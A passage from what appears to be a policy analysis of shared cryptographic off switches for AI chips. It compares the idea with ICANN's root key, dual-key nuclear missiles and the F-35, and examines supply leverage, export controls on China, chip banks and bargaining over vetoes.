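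Splitting the key also does not reduce the panopticon effect. Whoever collects the evidence that key holders need for licensing decisions learns a great deal about other countries' AI projects, even if they cannot sign a licence themselves. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) calls computing power "almost a textbook case" of both effects because so few firms supply it. An operating licence would extend these effects to chips that customers have already bought.

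### The internet's root key

The internet's root key is a closer technical match because it is a real signing key that requires a quorum to use. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures protect these translations from forgery, and the chain of signatures leads up to one root key. ICANN, a California non-profit corporation, is responsible for this key through an affiliate. The key is held at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Management in 2020*).

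The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) of IANA, the part of ICANN that looks after the root, requires three of seven "crypto officers" to take part before anyone can activate the device that holds the key. Other volunteers hold seven shares of a second key, which protects the backups, and five of those shares are needed to recover it. None of these people may be affiliated with ICANN. They come from several countries, although five of the twelve stand-ins on IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* page are from the United States. Blocking activation would therefore take refusals from five officers, and blocking a recovery would take refusals from three backup holders.

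The signatures also expire, as an operating licence does. Each lasts at most 21 days, and the officers normally meet every three months to produce a new set. If signing stopped for long enough, computers that check the signatures would reject answers from the root.

But the three-of-seven rule gives the officers less power than it appears to, because they hold metal keys to safe deposit boxes at the two American sites, not pieces of the root key. The boxes contain the smartcards that activate the device, and IANA's published policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card. The rule therefore depends on locks, guards, cameras and witnesses rather than on the mathematics that secures a threshold signature.

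The operator has written instructions for getting past those locks. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the boxes on camera and sign without the officers if the officers are unavailable and the signatures are about to expire. If both sites are out of reach, staff may create a temporary key somewhere else.

In 2020 the pandemic kept the officers from travelling. Davies, who runs IANA, asked the internet community about the options, which included drilling the boxes open or having officers send in their keys. Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the cards without the officers present "will shatter confidence" in the system. Four officers sent their keys to ICANN staff, who stood in for them at the April ceremony (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). The staff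 produced signatures covering nine months instead of the usual three (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 41*, 2020).

The officers had agreed to this and ICANN broadcast the ceremony live, so it wasn't a seizure of power, but it showed that the system could run without them in the room. Signing so far ahead protects against refusals as well as absences, because reluctant officers have little leverage when nine months of signatures are already stored. States sharing an off switch could store licences in the same way to prevent any one of them from using a refusal as leverage, but they would then be unable to stop a dangerous computation quickly.

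A political test came in 2022. On 28 February, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister Fedorov (2022) asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains, including .ru, shut down root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and help revoke the certificates that secure Russian websites. ICANN refused. Its chief executive replied that it had "no sanction-levying authority", according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*. Olive, an ICANN vice-president, wrote in *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* (2022) that, for country domains, ICANN mostly validates requests from the country itself.

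ICANN's refusal is good evidence that an institution with a narrow mandate can resist a sympathetic request, but it is little evidence about split keys. Fedorov didn't ask the key holders for anything, and they couldn't have helped him. The officers' quorum protects the root key from theft and misuse, but other people decide what the root contains. IANA's policy allows the root key to sign only the keys that others use to sign the root each day. Anyone with authority over the list of domains could have deleted .ru from it, and the daily signatures would have covered the shortened list.

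The request also came from a government with no legal power over ICANN. The internet engineer Conrad (2022), in *Ukraine request yikes*, made an exception for "a court/executive order in ICANN's jurisdiction", meaning an American one. He suggested that even such an order might fail, citing a 2014 ruling by a court in Washington that a top-level domain was not subject to seizure.

According to Farrell and Newman, successive US administrations avoided using the internet as a chokepoint because they thought an open network served American interests and because they had promised to keep government control light. The United States gave up its formal role in ICANN in 2016, after years of foreign pressure. The same administrations collected enormous amounts of foreign data from American internet companies, so their restraint about cutting countries off did not extend to surveillance. Still, that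 restraint lasted through several presidencies, which suggests that norms and interests can restrain a host that has the physical means to interfere.

The operators of the computers that check the internet's root signatures can also choose which root key to trust, a choice that the owner of an AI chip with a permanent public key would not have. Davies calls changing the root key "uniquely complex" because operators all over the world have to update their settings, but they can do it. A country that lost its domains could set up a rival root and tell its networks to use it. A host that abused the root key would therefore risk losing its users.

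### Nuclear weapons with two governments in control

From 1959 to 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor nuclear missiles in Britain. The two governments had agreed in 1958 that any launch would be a joint decision, so a British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, British crews brought most of the missiles to a high state of readiness, and neither government tried to act without the other.

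The arrangement therefore held in a severe crisis, although nobody tested it by trying to get around a refusal. Britain's veto covered only the Thors in Britain, and the United States could have launched other missiles from its own territory. Similarly, a state that shares control of one set of AI chips but has plenty of others outside the scheme could still use those others.

Custody was the weak point for other weapons in Europe. American bombs were loaded on allied aircraft, ready for use, and members of Congress who visited in 1960 worried that only a few American guards kept allied forces from taking them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links, the locks that Sastry and colleagues cite as a precedent for AI, for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

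Arming a weapon then required a code, and within NATO the United States held the codes. The locks protected American control from the countries where the weapons stood and gave the allies no share of it. The allies had a veto because their own pilots would have to fly the mission.

Turkey later provided a partial test. After the attempted coup of July 2016, Turkish authorities cut off outside power to Incirlik air base, where independent analysts believed the United States stored dozens of nuclear bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. There is no public sign that anyone in Turkey gained access to a weapon, let alone the ability to use one. The Turkish government could disrupt the base's operations, but guards and locks still kept it from the bombs.

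Two-party control suits nuclear weapons because they are normally meant to stay unused. Either government can refuse to approve their use without depriving anyone of a service. But key holders who refuse to renew licences for AI chips shut down businesses and research. The nuclear precedent therefore supports joint approval of a rare and dangerous training run much better than joint approval of everyday computing.

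### The F-35 and the supposed kill switch

The F-35 is an American-designed stealth fighter that many allied air forces own and fly. In March 2025 the United States paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and European commentators asked whether it could also ground its allies' F-35s with a hidden kill switch. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office said no such switch existed. Officials in Belgium and Switzerland also rejected the idea, and no public evidence of a switch has emerged.

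The denial did not settle the worry, because owners need American help to keep the aircraft useful. The programme manages a common pool of spare parts, and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, supplies software updates. The aircraft also relies on mission data files to recognise enemy radars and missiles, and laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida prepare most of these files. Britain, Australia and Canada have a joint laboratory for their own files, but it is on the same base. An F-35 would keep flying if this support ended, but it would gradually become less effective and harder to repair. Israel has bargained for more independence, including its own electronic systems, so dependence is partly negotiable.

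Turkey's partnership in the F-35 programme did not protect it in a serious dispute with the United States. It was one of nine partner countries, and its factories made parts for the aircraft. In 2019 the United States expelled it from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system, and Turkey never took home the F-35s it had ordered. The United States could keep the aircraft, so it did not need a kill switch.

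An installed AI chip depends much less on its supplier than an F-35 does. It needs no mission data and few replacement parts, and it can run for years without new software. A hidden switch would add little to the power the United States already has over an F-35, because the jet's owner needs constant support. On an AI chip, an operating licence or a compulsory update would create a dependence that the owner didn't have before. The F-35 dispute is therefore a poor reason to dismiss worries about off switches in chips.

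### Where sharing held

Formal shares of control protected the partners only against actions that required those shares. The United States could not launch a Thor missile from Britain without a British officer, and Britain's veto held. But the United States also obtained Swift's records, threatened Swift with sanctions and expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, all without needing to win a vote. ICANN's staff likewise have a procedure for using the root key without its officers, though they have used officers' cards only with permission.

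Hosting a system did not decide the outcome either. Europe hosted Swift in 2018 but could not keep the Iranian banks connected, and Turkey hosted American bombs that it could not use. The advantage went to whoever could punish the operator or withhold something essential, such as a code or an aircraft. That was usually the United States, so we cannot separate the effects of shared control from those of American power in these cases. A dispute between two equally strong key holders might go differently.

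The choice of cases also overrepresents failures, because when a quorum deters a government from asking for something improper, there is no dispute to write about. Swift's refusal in the 1990s and ICANN's in 2022 are known only because somebody made a request.

When Swift and ICANN refused, both could present themselves as neutral services whose job was to keep a network running. Swift told investigators to take their requests to the banks, and ICANN told Ukraine that it had no authority to punish anyone. A body created to share control of an off switch for dangerous AI chips couldn't give that reason, because stopping the chips would be its job. Each time it refused, it would have to argue that the particular request was unjustified, perhaps to a government that insisted the danger was real.

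## Control of fabrication and the power to withhold future chips

The United States kept Turkey from flying the F-35s it had ordered by not delivering them. A state that controls the supply of AI chips can treat a buyer the same way, and splitting a signing key would not prevent it. The argument that shared keys leave this supply leverage in place has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Shared keys govern only chips that a buyer already has.
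2. Those chips lose value as they age and as faster ones appear.
3. A few states control the supply of new chips.
4. Those states therefore keep power over buyers, no matter how many states share the keys.

Those who control chip fabrication could withhold future chips before any off switch existed, so the argument does not show that sharing the keys would give anyone new power. The argument matters because a state might accept a shared switch believing that nobody could then coerce it through its chips.

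### What the keys cannot reach

The first premise is nearly true by definition, because a signature that lets a chip run cannot make a company sell one. Even the factory controls that Aarne and Petrie propose could only prevent a factory from making the wrong chip. The factory could still refuse to sell the right chip to a particular country.

A supplier can stop chips already in use mainly by withholding a compulsory update. States can bring that power under the shared key by requiring a joint signature on every update. The supplier would still control repairs and spare parts.

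### How fast chips lose value

AI chips rarely wear out before their owners replace them. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud service offered Nvidia's P100 until nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's offered the V100 until eight years after its launch. Both companies retired the chips for reasons other than failure. On one American research cluster, operators replaced fewer than 1% of their A100s and H100s per year, although that rate is based on only six replacements.

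Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that the chips have a much shorter life, because heat and electrical stress damage them and newer models make three-year-old ones uneconomic. Company accounts use figures in between. Six years is common, but Amazon cut its figure to five for some servers in February 2025, citing the pace of AI development, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026). The dispute continued in November 2026, when Rajgopal's *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* described the investor Michael Burry and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as taking opposite sides.

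Suppliers' leverage from withholding chips depends more on how fast other states' computing power grows than on how long a chip lasts. As an illustration, suppose suppliers cut off one state completely, and its stock of computing power and the other states' stock both start at 100. The other states' stock doubles every year, while the cut-off state retires 20% of its own each year, roughly what a five-year chip life implies.

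| Years after the cut-off | Cut-off state's stock | Other states' stock | Cut-off state's relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| 2 | 64 | 400 | 16% |
| 3 | 51 | 800 | 6% |

After three years the state's relative position is 0.8³ ÷ 2³, or about 6% of where it began. If it retired no chips, or made just enough to replace those it retired, it would still fall to 12.5%. Doubling the lifetime of its chips, so that it retired 10% a year, would raise the result only to about 9%. Most of the decline therefore comes from the other states' growth.

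A yearly doubling is a cautious assumption by recent standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Its *Data Insights* puts growth over a more recent year at 2.6-fold, which would leave the cut-off state with about 3% of its relative position after three years. However, Epoch AI also finds that growth in the computing power of new chips sold each quarter has slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in the total stock fell to 40% a year, the state would keep about 19% of its relative position.

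The harm depends on what the state uses the chips for. A government that runs hospitals and tax offices on them still has half its original computing power after three years, and better software may let it do more with what remains. But the 6% figure matters if the government fears a rival's military or scientific lead.

### Sudden and slow coercion

An off switch acts much faster than a refusal to sell. If the same state's chips ran on weekly licences and the licences stopped coming, it would have no computing power within a week. In the illustration, a refusal to sell takes about nine months to halve the state's relative position, and the state can keep using every working chip it has.

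The delay gives the state time to negotiate, find another supplier, smuggle in chips, or expand its own factories. The supplying country loses sales for as long as it refuses to sell, and its companies have reason to lobby against the refusal. Shared keys can therefore prevent the supplier from coercing the state suddenly by switching off its existing chips, but the supplier can still apply slower pressure by withholding new ones.

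Slow coercion might still be decisive if AI speeds up its own development. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state with a lead could use its AI systems to build better ones, until lagging states had practically no chance of catching up. A buyer that needed two years to find new suppliers might by then be too far behind to recover.

### Who controls new supply

The third premise depends on the four stages that are hardest to replace: designing the chip, printing its circuits with light (lithography), fabricating it, and supplying the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon account for most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). The Chinese company Huawei is the most important designer outside the United States. Most of the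 figures for China below come from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) and a longer Epoch AI report on the same subject.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google and Amazon (United States) | Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced machines | Its own advanced machines are unlikely before 2030 |
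| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) | SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, and TSMC 224 million |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nvidia may have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers |

No state controls all four stages, so supply is already a form of shared control. A leading chip has to pass through every stage, and a state that hosts the only supplier at one of them can stop the others from making the chip, much as any one holder can block a licence that needs every holder's signature. The United States has more influence than the table suggests, because it applies its export rules to many foreign products made with American technology.

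A buyer that the US government blocks has few other suppliers. Google's chips are an alternative to Nvidia's, but Google and its partner Broadcom are American companies under the same export rules. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Huawei's output for all of 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, and China needs those chips itself.

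Some buyers can retaliate when they are denied chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to China to get China to restart its shipments of essential supply-chain materials. China could bargain because it controlled materials the United States needed, but most countries that import AI chips have nothing comparable to withhold.

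### The controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The longest test of supply leverage is the American attempt to limit China's access to AI chips. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most powerful chips and of advanced chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with slower versions that fell just within the limits. The government tightened the limits a year later, and Aarne and Petrie note that widespread smuggling then replaced the legal workarounds. In December 2024 the government also restricted high-bandwidth memory.

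Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to much of the world. The Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April, scrapped the Diffusion Rule in May, and allowed the H20 again in July. Later it permitted sales of the stronger H200 with a 25% tariff, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recounts.

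In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A shared key and an open design might have eased that suspicion, but they would not have made the supply of H20s more reliable.

By late November 2026 the US government was both enforcing the controls and loosening them. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that federal investigators were examining whether Nvidia's customers had illegally rerouted chips to China, and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms. Documents also showed that the administration had approved huge sales to Chinese companies. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in the same month the government and the American AI laboratories acted against chip smuggling, Chinese firms' rental of chips abroad, and the use of American models' outputs to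 train Chinese models.

In the largest known leak, the chip manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, according to Longterm Wiki. When engineers took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, they found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. China was therefore less independent of foreign suppliers than it appeared.

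Huawei's production in 2026 still depends partly on such supply. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips:

- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity.
- 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier.
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- 80,000 use other smuggled memory.

Stockpiles and smuggling therefore account for about a third of the chips. Nvidia will make about four times as many, and its best current chip is, by its specifications, about seven times as powerful as Huawei's. Chinese software widens the gap in practice. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

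Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia to work out how much heat the rooftop cooling equipment could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. They identified four buildings likely to contain AI chips, three of them operating. From opening dates and Huawei's sales records, they estimated that there were about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000.

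Horinger is probably one of the three largest AI data centres that Cottier and Bye found in China. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times its computing power, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Comparing single sites could mislead if China spreads its chips more widely, but the estimates of Huawei's total production also suggest that China is behind.

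The controls have held back China's computing power more than its models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year while the United States kept its advantage in chips. By November 2026, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months under the tighter controls. That lag would be small given that Nvidia's chips for 2026 have about 25 times the total computing power of Huawei's.

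This record is better evidence that suppliers can limit a rival than that they can make it obey. The United States mostly wanted to slow China down, and did not offer to lift the controls in return for a particular concession. When the two governments bargained over chips in 2025, China got the sales it wanted. A smaller country with no factories or critical materials would be in a much weaker position.

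### Is the chokepoint weakening?

Chatham House argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint for AI. Smuggling is hard to stop because demand is so high. Developers can also improve models through better algorithms instead of more chips, as DeepSeek did. And a country may gain more from spreading small, specialised models through its economy than from training the most powerful one.

The second point is the most serious for supply leverage, since better algorithms would let a cut-off state do more with the chips it has. But states with more chips can use the same algorithms, and Aarne and Petrie expect these states to train stronger models too and stay ahead as everyone's models improve. The gap would close only if extra computing power stopped being useful, or if the cut-off state kept its better methods secret.

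Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. It also warns America's partners against relying for their security on AI systems they do not control, because American policy is unpredictable. That warning makes sense only if the supplier has power over those partners.

If chips became less important, an off switch would also matter less, because it acts on the same chips. Sudden coercion by switching chips off and slow coercion by withholding new ones would both weaken, and the switch would be less useful against dangerous AI. Shared keys would be no better at countering the power to withhold future chips.

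Ansari raises a different possibility, that chips remain important but more countries learn to make them. Governments can require off switches in chips today because so few factories make the best ones. Once other factories catch up, buyers who dislike the switch can buy from them instead. Using this leverage may cause those factories to catch up sooner. Ansari cites a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's innovation. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the American controls to faster chip production in China, though such a correlation cannot show how fast China would have moved without them.

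Forecasts for this decade favour the present suppliers. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 reaches 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply it in 2028, its output that year would be about 11% of Nvidia's. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes faster growth in Huawei's production but still projects that its computing power will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

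The period after 2030 is much less certain. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits by then, and China may have better lithography machines. If work on off-switch hardware started now, it would become widespread between about 2032 and 2034, based on the development times Ansari cites. Today's suppliers might therefore lose some of their power to insist on the switch just as it came into general use.

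### The maker of the next generation chooses the keys

Control of chip supply also gives power over the sharing arrangement, because someone has to put the public keys into every new chip. In FlexHEG, the manufacturer does this when it assembles the device. Petrie's security blocks store their keys in mask ROM, as Ansari describes, a kind of memory whose contents are part of the pattern that prints the circuit. In both designs, the key holders' power over a chip depends on which keys the factory installs.

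Suppose five states share the key to every AI chip in the world, and the state that controls production has the next generation made to accept only its own key. The five still control the older chips, but if total computing power doubles each year and owners retire 20% of the older chips annually, those chips will make up 40% of the world's computing power after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. The state could take over the off switch this way without breaking any cryptography or winning a vote.

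Buyers could find this out in advance if the design were open, and the inspectors that Aarne and Petrie want in the factories could refuse to approve the design. The producing state could expel the inspectors, but that would be as public as renouncing the agreement. Open designs and inspection therefore make it difficult to change the keys secretly, but they do much less to stop the state from changing them publicly, since buyers who need new chips may have no other supplier.

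A state with its own chip factories could also make chips without the switch. Aarne and Petrie accept that nothing in existing chips could prevent this. They consider it less dangerous than a sudden withdrawal, because the state would leave the agreement gradually, giving others a chance to react.

With growth this fast, a gradual exit could take less than a year. If a state stopped installing the switch at the start of a year in which its computing power doubled from 100 to 200 units and it retired 20 old units, 120 of its 200 units would be outside the scheme by the end of the year. China could not leave nearly so fast on Huawei's present output. The United States could not do it alone either while it needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch chipmaking machines, although machines already installed would keep working for some time after its partners objected.

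Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories and some of their equipment, and inspecting them at random, to detect an exit early. They would also restrict large clusters of ungoverned chips. These rules close a loophole, but they can make buyers more dependent. A country that is refused chips could need the other members' permission before building simple AI chips of its own. In that case, the rules accompanying the shared switch, rather than the key itself, would increase supply leverage.

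### Promises to keep selling

The simplest remedy is a treaty in which producing states promise to keep supplying every member that follows the rules. The promise has to cover a share of production, because a fixed number of chips loses value quickly. If world output doubles every year, an annual supply of 10,000 chips of the same type will halve as a share of the total each year. The promise should also cover the latest generation of chips, because a supplier could otherwise meet its obligations with old stock.

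The hard part of a supply guarantee is deciding when a supplier may stop selling chips. Producers will want to cut off a member that breaks the safety rules, but if they can judge violations themselves, the guarantee gives members little protection. The members could instead decide by the same threshold they use for licences. If four of five states must approve a licence, for example, two would have to oppose further sales before a supplier could suspend them. This would give the members shared control over future chip sales, which the keys don't provide, but only as long as the supplier obeyed the vote.

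Importers might use the switch to enforce the producing state's promise to keep selling chips. If that state's own chips also need licences signed by four of the five states, any two importers could refuse to sign until it resumed sales. They would then be using the switch to coerce another state in a trade dispute, which sharing it was supposed to prevent. The producer could also escape the threat within a few years by putting different keys in its new chips.

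Buyers have good reason to want more than a statement of policy, since the AI Diffusion Rule was abandoned about four months after it was published. A producer could back a promise to keep selling chips by depositing money that it would lose if it stopped sales without approval, although a state that wanted to hold back a military rival might gladly accept that loss.

### Stockpiles and a chip bank

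A country can also stockpile components before it loses access to them. Before the December 2024 controls took effect, Chinese firms built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1–2 million of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The stockpile gave Chinese chipmakers roughly two years, during which their domestic suppliers began to produce such memory.

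Finished chips are harder to stockpile because a country has to keep up with growth as well as replace old equipment. In the illustration, a state with 100 units of computing power would need 120 more in the first year to keep pace, 240 in the second and 480 in the third. To withstand a three-year cut-off without falling behind, it would need a reserve more than eight times its working stock, and a country able to buy that many chips would gain more by using them than by storing them.

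A reserve of chips without off switches also creates a security problem, because other states will suspect that the owner means to build a secret data centre, which is one of the main dangers Aarne and Petrie want inspectors to look for. If the chips do have switches, the reserve protects the country against a refusal to sell it more chips, but not against a refusal to license the ones it has.

The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a shared stockpile of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. It filled the stockpile in 2019 with about 90 tonnes, enough to run one large reactor for around three years. A member state can buy from it at market prices if its normal supply fails in exceptional circumstances and it complies with the agency's safeguards against weapons use. The agency's director general decides on each request under criteria that the governing board set in advance, so suppliers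 can't veto individual sales.

The rules of a nuclear fuel bank would transfer to chips more easily than its storage. Uranium keeps for decades, and a reactor needs about the same amount every year. A chip bank would have to replace its contents constantly, perhaps by taking 5% of each quarter's production and selling its oldest chips. If suppliers refused to refill it during a long dispute, its chips would lose value just as the cut-off state's own chips would. The nuclear fuel market also has several large suppliers in different political blocs, so the fuel bank is a backup for a rare failure. Nearly all the chips in a chip bank today would come from the supply chain that the buyer wanted protection from.

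A chip bank would suit a small country in a short dispute. A few tens of thousands of current chips could keep its public services and universities supplied for a year or two while it negotiated. A reserve that size would make little difference to a major power competing at the frontier. The bank would need a host that couldn't easily seize the chips, and preferably several sites in different countries.

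### Dividing the supply chain

Aarne and Petrie mention that states could deliberately spread chip production so that no state or bloc could make chips alone. This would mainly make it harder for a state to leave the shared system and make ungoverned chips, because it would need help from states that had reasons to object. Today's supply chain already has some of this effect, though nobody designed it for that purpose.

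However, each indispensable supplier can also withhold chips from everyone. Suppose production has three stages, each in a different state. All three states have to cooperate to make a chip, so none can leave the agreement and make chips by itself, but any one of them can stop all supply. If each stage had a second supplier, with all six suppliers in different states, production would stop only if both suppliers at the same stage refused. But eight combinations of three states, instead of one, could then make ungoverned chips together.

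States therefore face a tradeoff like the one in setting the signing threshold. If the supply chain has many indispensable members, it is hard for a state to leave the arrangement but easy for a member to withhold supplies. Spare suppliers protect buyers from being cut off, but they also make it easier for states to leave. Two suppliers at each stage may be a reasonable compromise if they belong to rival blocs that would watch each other. Establishing second suppliers would be slow and expensive, especially in lithography, where ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines.

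States could also slow the growth that makes old chips lose their value. Aarne and Petrie suggest capping each state's total computing power, which would require good tracking of chips but no off switch. In the illustration, if the cap held other states' stock at 100, a state that lost its suppliers would keep 51% of its relative position after three years instead of 6%. The states best placed to grow would give up the most, and they are largely the ones that control the supply.

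## What a key is worth to a strong state and a weak one

States would have to negotiate any cap on computing power or any promise to keep selling chips, and the chip-producing states would start with most of the advantages. A key to the off switch gives a weaker state something to bargain with. The key's value depends on how each side would fare if the talks failed.

### How a veto changes the bargain

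In bargaining theory, a side's fallback is what it would get without a deal. Neither side accepts less than its fallback, so the two negotiate over the surplus, the amount by which the total value of a deal exceeds both fallbacks combined. If the two sides are equally patient and can freely divide the benefits, they split the surplus equally under the standard solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950.

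Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Two states have 100 units of benefit from AI to share.

| | Strong state | Weak state | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks without a veto | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| Resulting split | 90 | 10 | |
| Fallbacks with a mutual veto | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Resulting split | 75 | 25 | |

Without a veto, the strong state can walk away from the talks and keep 85 units. A deal is worth 10 units more to the two states combined than a breakdown, and each gets 5. With a mutual veto, a breakdown shuts down both states' chips. The strong state's fallback drops to 60, while the weak state's rises to 10 because it loses its few chips but no longer faces a rival that is pulling ahead. A deal now gives each state 15 units more than its fallback.

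The strong state's share is always 50 plus half the difference between the two states' fallbacks. The veto cuts that difference from 80 to 50, which moves 15 units to the weak state. The strong state still gets three times as much as the weak one, even though both hold the same key. With the veto, a breakdown also wastes 30 units instead of 10.

The weak state's threat is believable here because a stop would leave it 10 units, while letting the strong state carry on would leave it 5. If a stop left it only 2, carrying out the threat would leave it 3 units worse off, and the strong state might ignore the threat. The split also depends on which state can wait longer. A strong state with enough stored licences to outwait its rival might take two-thirds of the surplus, which would give it 80 units and the weak state 20.

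### Why the gap stays open

Several things can push the split back towards 90 and 10. The table changes one at a time, again with invented numbers.

| What changes | Fallbacks | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (mutual veto, as above) | 60 and 10 | 75 and 25 |
| The strong state has many chips outside the scheme | 75 and 5 | 85 and 15 |
| Better algorithms let it do more with its exempt chips | 70 and 10 | 80 and 20 |
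| It answers a veto with trade sanctions | 58 and 2 | 78 and 22 |
| It has replaced its chips with ones that have no switch | 85 and 5 | 90 and 10 |

As with a general stop, a state loses less if it uses little AI or has chips the switch can't reach. A weak state that uses little AI can therefore make a strong threat with its veto, but the threat weakens as the state adopts the AI it bargained for. A state that owns few chips can still lose a lot. If its hospitals rent computing from data centres in the strong state, stopping those data centres also stops the hospitals' systems.

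Algorithms are harder to share out than chips. Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, cite an estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, a state could get eight times as much out of the same chips. A rival that took a year for each halving would get four times as much, so the ratio between them would double even if neither added a chip. Aarne and Petrie expect AI systems to speed up this research, which favours whichever state can run more of them. The effect depends on how much the leader keeps secret.

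A strong state can also put pressure on the other key holders. It might threaten to impose tariffs or withdraw military protection to make a government sign or refuse to sign. Buyers of American chips may already make large concessions. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates secured a framework for a vast AI campus with American chips, and accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. This evidence is indirect, since nobody holds a chip key yet, but a government in that position would think hard before refusing a signature that Washington wanted.

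The ability to leave matters most in the long run, because a chip-producing state's fallback rises back towards 85 as it replaces its old chips with ones that have no switch. A weak state's veto is therefore worth most at the start, and the weak state does best to trade it early for something that lasts.

### Guarantees for states that fall behind

Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of lasting promise. A balance-of-power guarantee stops any major state from getting too far ahead in AI. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead, but commits it not to use AI in ways that threaten other states' security, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

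They list several ways to preserve the balance of power, apart from the cap on total computing.

| What states would agree to | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Cap the size of models, datasets or training runs | Algorithms keep improving under the cap |
| Cap how well models score on tests of capability | Developers could hide abilities, and a state with more chips could still run more copies |
| Share access to the leading models | Chips could enforce this only with help from a trusted intermediary |
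| Give each bloc a veto over the others' computing or training runs | A breakdown hurts everyone |
| Do all frontier development in one international project | Governments would find it very hard to accept |
| Keep military forces near their present size | AI might bring a military advantage without new weapons, for example through hacking |

The mutual veto gives lagging states the leverage described earlier. A narrower version could apply only to training runs that push the frontier, or to large new deployments of existing models, rather than to all computing. Aarne and Petrie think this version would be harder to build, but blocking one training run would hurt the weak state much less than stopping everything, so a rival is more likely to believe the threat.

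A sovereignty guarantee requires less of the leader but is harder to check. States can foresee some dangerous technologies, such as advanced missile defence, and the United States and the Soviet Union once restricted missile defence by treaty. But inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research system to rule out technologies that nobody has thought of yet. A second version would commit the leader not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons for attack. Military drones, for instance, might provide proof that developers had trained their AI to refuse offensive missions. Aarne and Petrie count this among their most speculative ideas.

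Leading states would much rather guarantee other states' sovereignty than preserve the balance of power, provided others would believe the guarantee. Lagging states have reason to hold out for the balance of power while they still have leverage. If they accept the weaker promise of sovereignty, an unforeseen weapon may appear only after they have fallen too far behind to object.

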